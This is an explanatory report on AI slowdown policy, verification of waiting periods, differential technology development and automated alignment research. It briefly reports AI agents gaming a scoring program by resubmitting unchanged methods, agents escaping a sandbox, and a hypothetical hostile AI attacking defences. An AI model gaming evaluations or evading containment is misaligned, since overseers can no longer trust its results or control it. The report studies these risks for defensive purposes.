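Some critics suspect that the leading companies want rules to keep competitors out. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, as saying that rules suited to laboratories with large legal teams would let established companies set the terms and shut out newcomers. He also objects that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not the officials who would control it.

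The timing adds to the suspicion. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and Amodei's essay appeared eleven days later. Tech Trenches points out that the company had told investors in October that it had delayed a training run by more than a month. The essay cited this delay, which the prospectus had listed as a business risk, as an example of responsible behaviour. The shares rose by about 7% on the day the essay appeared, though index funds had to buy them that day anyway.

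A common speed limit would suit a company that is ahead. It could be careful without losing its lead, and it would have less to fear from a reckless newcomer. But parts of Amodei's plan are hard to explain if the company only wants protection from competitors. Government agencies could block its products. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei also says that complying with the law shouldn't shield companies from lawsuits and that individual states should remain free to pass stricter rules. A waiting period for frontier models would fall on the companies that build them, but not on a start-up that makes videos with an existing model.

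Le Pogam's worry about officials is harder to answer. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes it seriously. If regulators may stop whatever they judge too risky, a government could use that power to punish a company it dislikes. A fixed rule, such as a cap on the share of computing power that goes into capabilities research, applies to everyone equally and leaves officials less to decide. It is also cruder, because it slows safe and dangerous research alike.

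### How much time would the proposals buy?

Lifland and his colleagues used a computer model of AI progress to estimate what Amodei's measures would achieve. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran a version of the same model for a later milestone. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.)

| Measure | What it delays | Delay | Who ran the model |
|---|---|---|---|
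| Wait of 60–90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| Same | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| Wait of 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Wait of 14 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| Same | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| Same | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
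| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |

The two-week wait delays AI more than the six-week one because it applies to every new model, which slows the feedback loop in which each model helps to build the next. The six-week delay happens only once, at one stage of one model.

A simple equation shows how the waits add up. Let $A$ be the capability of the newest model, and suppose that it grows in proportion to the capability of the model researchers are allowed to use, which is $w$ days old:

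$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \frac{A(t-w)}{\tau}.$$

If $\tau$ is 180 days and there is no wait, $A$ grows tenfold in about 415 days. With a wait of $w$ days, it grows at the rate $r/\tau$, where $r = e^{-rw/\tau}$. A 14-day wait delays the tenfold increase by about 31 days, a 60-day wait by about 122 days and a 90-day wait by about 175 days. The delay is longer than the wait because slower progress leaves researchers with weaker tools later on. It is much shorter than the delay a full stop would cause, because researchers keep using the previous model, which is nearly as good. These results resemble Gould and Bostock's, but the resemblance means little because the 180 days and the tenfold increase are invented.

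Pretraining, the first and broadest stage of building a language model, now uses a small part of a company's resources. Qian cites an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power would fall from 67% in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026. If pretraining also accounted for 7% of progress, pausing it for six weeks would delay overall progress by about three days. Lifland did not calculate the delay this way, and a share of computing power is only a rough guide to importance. Other work continues during the pause, and the training run can start in January with better methods than it would have had in November. Lifland suspects that his model slightly underestimates the delay. Anthropic's stated purpose was also to improve security and alignment, which the number of days does not measure.

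Lifland's estimates for the waiting period are probably too high for the law Amodei proposes. He assumed that the waiting period would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement, but the law would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities. All his figures are also medians from wide distributions.

The group's forecasts have moved too far in three months to support precise claims about a delay of two weeks. Its model originally used METR's measurements of the length of programming tasks that AI can complete to predict when AI would take over programming. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method had huge weaknesses, since nobody knew what length would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice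 its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In August the group's most bullish forecaster had given even odds that AI research would be fully automated before 2029. By November, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all of the group's forecasters expected it in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

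The comparison between measures is more reliable than the dates. A recurring limit on how AI helps to build AI delays progress more than postponing one training run, and longer waits delay it more than short ones. The AI Futures Project has suggested a wait of nine months. In the equation above, that adds about 440 days to the time the tenfold increase takes, which is within the year or two that Amodei wants but about twice as long as the current American lead. The United States could probably adopt the 60- to 90-day wait without losing its lead, but it would gain only a few months.

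### What would anyone have to check?

Nobody outside Anthropic can currently confirm that it delayed anything. As Tech Trenches complains, outsiders never saw the original November date or any sign that training was due to start. The company also decides when its security work is good enough for training to begin.

An auditor of a waiting period would have to know when each model existed, whether anyone used it too early, and what they used it for. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests a way to establish the first. Before using a new version of a model, the company sends the auditor a hash, a short code calculated from the model's exact weights. The waiting period starts that day, and until it ends, staff may use that version only for safety tests. If the company later changed the weights, the code would no longer match.

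A hash proves only that the company had finished a model by a certain date. To catch a model that nobody registered, the auditor would also need to see what is running on the company's computers, which is one reason embedded evaluators matter so much to Amodei's plan.

The purpose of the work is harder to establish. Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts safety research, but much research improves both safety and capabilities. To avoid arguing about each experiment, the AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to spend perhaps 25% of their computing power on safety research and publish the results and nearly all the code. A company could still smuggle capabilities research into this share, but its competitors could then use the discoveries for free. Another 70% would go to serving customers, which auditors can check more easily, leaving only 5% for secret work on capabilities.

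To verify a slowdown between countries, inspectors would probably have to start with chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify, because frontier AI requires it. Governments could track where advanced chips go, or require hardware that limits or reports how people use them. Chinese companies have rented restricted chips abroad for years, so tracking is far from perfect, but the trouble they have had since the rules tightened suggests that it can still make a difference.

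Monitoring chips makes it easier to detect large training runs than research on algorithms. A small team could improve algorithms with modest computing power, and each improvement would make a given limit on chips less effective. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban some research as well as large training runs, but a research ban is much more intrusive to enforce. Inspectors might need to interview scientists, protect whistleblowers and read records that companies and armies would prefer to keep secret.

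The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its new dialogue with China to start preparing such checks now, before either government has decided whether it wants a limit. This work would be a small burden compared with a pause. If the two countries wait until they are frightened enough to want an agreement, they may have only months to build an inspection system that each trusts the other not to cheat.

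## Can protective technology be sped up while dangerous technology is held back?

Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies while slowing dangerous ones. Much of its appeal is that a government can speed up a protective technology, for example by paying for a vaccine, without anyone else's agreement. A slowdown works best when rivals join it, and it is hard to check whether they have.

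The practice of differential technology development is much older than the term. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, finds an early example in the Mohists, a school of thinkers in ancient China. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states, and they helped threatened cities defend themselves to make conquest impractical.

Nielsen (2024) traces the term "differential technological development" to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. The introductory article *Differential technological development* quotes a later definition, in which Bostrom focuses especially on technologies that raise or lower existential risk. *Superintelligence* answers the common objection that people will eventually build whatever is feasible by arguing that when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what context also matter, and that funders can influence these things. For example, a vaccine is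 far more valuable if it arrives a year before the virus than a year after.

### Sorting technologies

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned the principle into something policymakers could use. It separates technologies that increase a risk from three kinds that reduce it. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Kind | What it does | In energy | In biology |
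|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Creates or worsens a danger | Coal power stations | Software for designing more contagious viruses |
| Safety | Makes the dangerous technology itself less harmful | Carbon capture at the chimney | Screening of DNA orders |
| Defensive | Protects people from the harm | Sea walls | Vaccines and air filters |
| Substitute | Provides the same benefit with less danger | Solar panels | Research on altered viruses that cannot spread |

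Sandbrink and colleagues model differential technology development on climate policy, which has favoured low-emission technologies over dirtier ones. They propose it as an addition to ordinary regulation. It requires people to foresee what a technology will do and to speed up or delay its arrival, and they find only that both are "sometimes viable". In the first version of *Differential technology development* (2022), they added that the approach can still help when a harmful technology has already spread widely. Solar power is a good example, since it became cheap more than a century after coal power did.

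Some simple arithmetic shows what a change of order can achieve. Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in $D$ years and the defence against it in $P$ years, so the world is exposed for $P-D$ years. Extra funding brings the defence forward by $a$ years. Because the two technologies may share some science, the danger also comes forward, by $ca$ years. The exposure becomes

$$(P-a)-(D-ca) = (P-D)-(1-c)\,a.$$

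If the danger is five years away and the defence eight, the world is exposed for three years. Let $c$ be the number of years the danger comes forward for each year the defence does. Bringing the defence forward by two years cuts the exposure to one year if the danger doesn't move ($c=0$), and to a year and a half if $c$ is 0.25. If $c$ is 1.5, the danger arrives in two years and the defence in six, so the exposure grows to four years.

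Doubling the speed of everything, as in the balanced acceleration that Trammell and Aschenbrenner study, would also halve the exposure to a year and a half, but no uniform speedup could make the defence arrive before the danger. If the order were changed so that the defence came first, the world would never face that danger undefended, whatever the overall pace.

### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, turned the idea into a political position in a 2023 essay on techno-optimism and updated it in *d/acc* (2025). He chose the name in reply to e/acc, or effective accelerationism, a movement that favours faster technological progress in general. The "d" stands for defensive, but also for decentralised, democratic and differential. Buterin shares the accelerationists' view that delay does enormous harm, but he wants to build specifically those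 tools that are better at protecting people than at harming them.

He would speed up four kinds of defence: physical, biological, digital and informational. Solar panels and batteries count as physical defence because they keep a town running when the grid fails. Informational defence includes Community Notes, a system on the social network X that shows a correction only if users who normally disagree with each other find it helpful.

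Buterin also wants defences that work even if the people in charge are incompetent or malicious. Bostrom had considered worldwide surveillance as a protection against easily made weapons. Buterin replies that the danger often comes from central authorities, and he thinks militaries are the most likely to cause an AI disaster. He also argues that democracy does best where defence is easy. His examples only partly support this, because he cites Switzerland but also mentions the castles of medieval lords, which were excellent defences but did little for the freedom of the peasants outside.

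The 2023 essay contained no specific plan for holding anything back. Critics concerned with AI safety told Buterin that superintelligence might be only a few years away, too soon for the defences to be ready. He called this the most compelling argument against his essay, and in 2025 he proposed two restraints.

The first is legal liability, which would fall mainly on the users of AI, since they decide what to do with it. The companies that offer or develop it would also be liable, since many users couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe. Buterin also suggests making the owners of computers and other equipment liable if an AI takes over that equipment and uses it to cause a disaster. That would give every company a reason to secure its systems, though it would also punish some of the attack's victims.

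If liability proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved their use every week. Each approval would cover every such chip in the world, so no government could exempt its own army. But because all three bodies would have to approve, any one of them could shut down nearly all advanced AI.

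Buterin thinks that a year of "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. COVID-19 vaccines, the best recent example, suggest a smaller ratio. The first ones took less than a year to develop, while vaccines often take about ten. By 2025 his programme also included a way to slow down, which he regards as temporary because he expects that whatever takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

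### Vaccines, sewage and air

Designing a vaccine is already fast. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, thanks partly to years of research on related viruses. US regulators authorised it eleven months later. Trials and manufacturing took nearly all of that time, so a better design tool would have saved two days at most. To shorten trials and manufacturing, governments need factories and trial networks ready before an outbreak.

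Tools for designing viruses have improved too. In September 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported that an AI model had written complete virus genomes, and that 16 of roughly 300 designs worked. The working viruses infect only bacteria, and the model's developers had excluded viruses that infect people from its training data. Leaving those out withheld a dangerous ability from the model without stopping research in the field, although a skilled team with the missing data might restore it.

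Companies that make DNA to order can refuse to make parts of dangerous pathogens. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers and their colleagues reported in *Science* that AI design tools could disguise toxins well enough to get past the software that screens orders. The researchers had warned the software's makers before publishing, so the makers could improve it before the weakness became public. The improved versions caught about 97% of the disguised sequences most likely to work. However, a customer can still look for a supplier that doesn't screen orders.

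Early detection and clean air can work against a virus nobody has seen before. If infections double every three and a half days, an outbreak found a week earlier is a quarter of the size. Standard sewage tests detect known viruses, but laboratories can also sequence all the genetic material in a sample and look for something new, though this costs more.

The evidence on air disinfection is mixed. During a measles outbreak in 1941, ultraviolet lamps in some classrooms near Philadelphia appeared to cut infections among susceptible pupils from 54% to 13%. Later school trials found much less benefit, perhaps because the children also mixed on buses. A randomised trial in Australian care homes, published in 2025, found a reduction of only about a tenth, and its main result could have been due to chance.

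This matters for Buterin's imagined 2042 pandemic, in which filtered air and voluntary precautions by 60% of people make the virus die out. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect three others on average. If clean air halves transmission and the precautions cut it by a further 40%, that number falls to 0.9 and the outbreak shrinks. If clean air cuts transmission by only a tenth, the number is 1.6 and the outbreak grows. The technology is promising, but its effect outside the laboratory is still too uncertain to rely on it alone.

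### Who finds the flaw first?

In computer security, the same AI can help both defenders and attackers. DARPA, the US defence research agency, held a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. In the final, in August 2025, the systems found 54 of the flaws planted by the organisers and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $150 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. An attacker with a similar system could find such flaws just as cheaply and exploit them instead of repairing them.

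A developer can help defenders by giving them a new model first. Anthropic did this with its Mythos model in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that maintain important software. OpenAI's limits on Astra's hacking tools have a similar purpose.

Early access to an AI model protects defenders better against attackers who later use the same model than against those who use a different or stronger one. Suppose a program has 20 serious flaws, and the defenders' AI finds 18 of them in time for repair. If the attackers use the same AI and it overlooks the same two flaws, they find nothing. If they use a different AI that finds any given flaw 90% of the time, they have a 99% chance of finding at least one of the remaining two.

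Finding a software flaw also doesn't protect users until they install a fix. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disable more than 200,000 computers, mostly ones whose owners had not installed the fix. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where to look for the flaw. Faster discovery will probably help large cloud companies, which can update their systems within hours, before it helps hospitals with old equipment, where it may help attackers first.

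Some defences depend less on this race. Buterin mentions formal verification, in which programmers prove mathematically that software does what its specification requires, and sandboxing, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer. A proof rules out whole classes of error in advance, but it can't catch mistakes in the specification itself. Sandboxes can also have flaws, as in the case of the agents that reached Hugging Face.

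### Can AI do the safety research?

AI safety is the hardest of the three cases because the protective work increasingly uses the same kind of system that creates the danger. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how much of this work AI agents can do alone. They chose ten known faults of language models, such as deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train it out of a small model.

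Each agent read about earlier research, proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the outcome. The agents shared their findings on a forum and repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours. They could not use test questions as training data or copy answers from a stronger AI.

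The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\frac{\text{new score}-\text{old score}}{1-\text{old score}}.$$

A model that improves from 60% to 80% has closed half of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of the shares closed on three to five tests, so a method that closed 90% of two gaps and none of a third scored zero, while one that closed 40% of each scored 40%. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

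The agents made progress on all ten faults. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better on almost every fault.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, excluding the computing power for training, while the researchers received $150. But the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' best method was the best of about 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The result is stronger evidence that cheap trial and error works on these problems than that AI has better ideas.

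They also let Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 examples, the resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released after full training. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet had optimised for the same kind of audit that produced the score.

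Chen and colleagues confirmed that the agents cheated on 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a lucky score. Since Claude Opus 4.8 also did the final check, subtler cheating may have gone unnoticed.

An earlier trial suggests that such results may not generalise far. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine AI agents looked for ways for a weak model to train a stronger one, as people may one day have to train superintelligence. A score of 0 meant the strong model ended up no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 meant it reached its full potential. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in a week. The agents then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. But when Anthropic tried the agents' best method on one of its commercial models, it found no statistically significant improvement.

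All these tasks had a score that the agents could try to raise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most important parts of alignment research have no such score. Someone has to judge whether a system that behaves well in tests will also behave well in the world, and developers cannot safely find out by releasing a dangerous system. If AI learns to do research that human reviewers approve of, its remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers miss.

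Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how people will combine evidence from many studies. Suppose that ten studies each have an even chance of missing a danger in a new model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 1 in 1,000. If there is also a 10% chance that all ten miss it because they rest on the same false assumption, the total chance rises to about 10%. Studies by copies of one AI are especially likely to share assumptions, and running more of them would not solve the problem.

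These difficulties affect capabilities research less, because developers can usually measure whether a model has become more capable. Automation could therefore speed up the dangerous work more than the protective work, which would put $c$ above 1 in the earlier formula.

### Technologies that are hard to sort

A tool's purpose does not reliably predict its effect. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences, because a well-defended country might feel safe enough to attack first. Governments have also funded experiments that make viruses more dangerous, partly to prepare for natural outbreaks. Buterin notes that such work may have caused the COVID-19 pandemic, whose origin remains unknown. The essay *Beyond Defensive Technology* explores whether developers could build tools that work only when used for defence. This is easy for an air filter but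 harder for software that finds security flaws, because attackers can use its results too.

Forecasts also go out of date quickly. A 2024 California bill would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Buterin points out that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained an excellent model for a reported $6 million. That figure excluded the cost of earlier research. A list of dangerous technologies drawn up today could become outdated in the same way.

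The best reply is to act only when a technology is clearly protective or clearly dangerous. Funders don't need to classify all of biology to see that detecting outbreaks is safer than making viruses more contagious. Markets also neglect many of the clear cases. An office owner pays for clean air, but much of the benefit goes to people the workers would otherwise have infected elsewhere. Nobody earns much from maintaining a free piece of software that thousands of companies depend on. Extra money can therefore do a lot of good in these cases without anyone having to predict the distant future.

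Someone still has to choose which projects to fund. One method that Buterin has helped develop, quadratic funding, gives a project the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A hundred donations of $1 earn $10,000, while a single donation of $100 earns $100, so the method favors projects that many people want. Buterin acknowledges the criticism that this becomes a popularity contest. Sewage monitoring would probably do badly in such a contest, which is a reason for governments to pay for it directly.

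Rivals make it much more difficult to hold a technology back than to speed one up. A country with good vaccines is safer even if nobody else cooperates. But if it alone stops a dangerous line of research, others can continue, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. Buterin makes the same argument against slowing technology in general, saying that whoever cheats most will get ahead. The argument also applies to the restraints he proposes, unless nearly every maker of advanced chips adopts them.

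### When the order settles the argument

Supporters and opponents of faster progress can both fund better sewage monitoring. If a defence needs no dangerous breakthrough and can be ready in time, they can deal with that risk without agreeing on how fast technology should progress overall. McAleese recommends differential development whether or not delaying AI would reduce the total risk.

Such defences would also make a hostile AI's task harder. Buterin argues that it would have to break into computers, release a disease or manipulate people, and that good defences could block all three. But a system much more intelligent than its opponents might find a form of attack that nobody had thought to defend against, and people might not get another chance to stop it.

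The dispute over speed arises again when the protective tool is itself advanced AI. In the experiment with Opus 4.8, the AI that did the safety work was nearly as capable as the one it was training. If that remains necessary, developers cannot build the protective AI long before the dangerous AI. A waiting period like Anthropic's lets researchers use each new model for safety work before it helps to build a successor. But if building each generation takes three months and making it safe takes six, safety work falls a year behind after four generations. Automation helps only if it speeds up the safety work more than the building. Otherwise the company has to slow down or release models it hasn't finished making safe.
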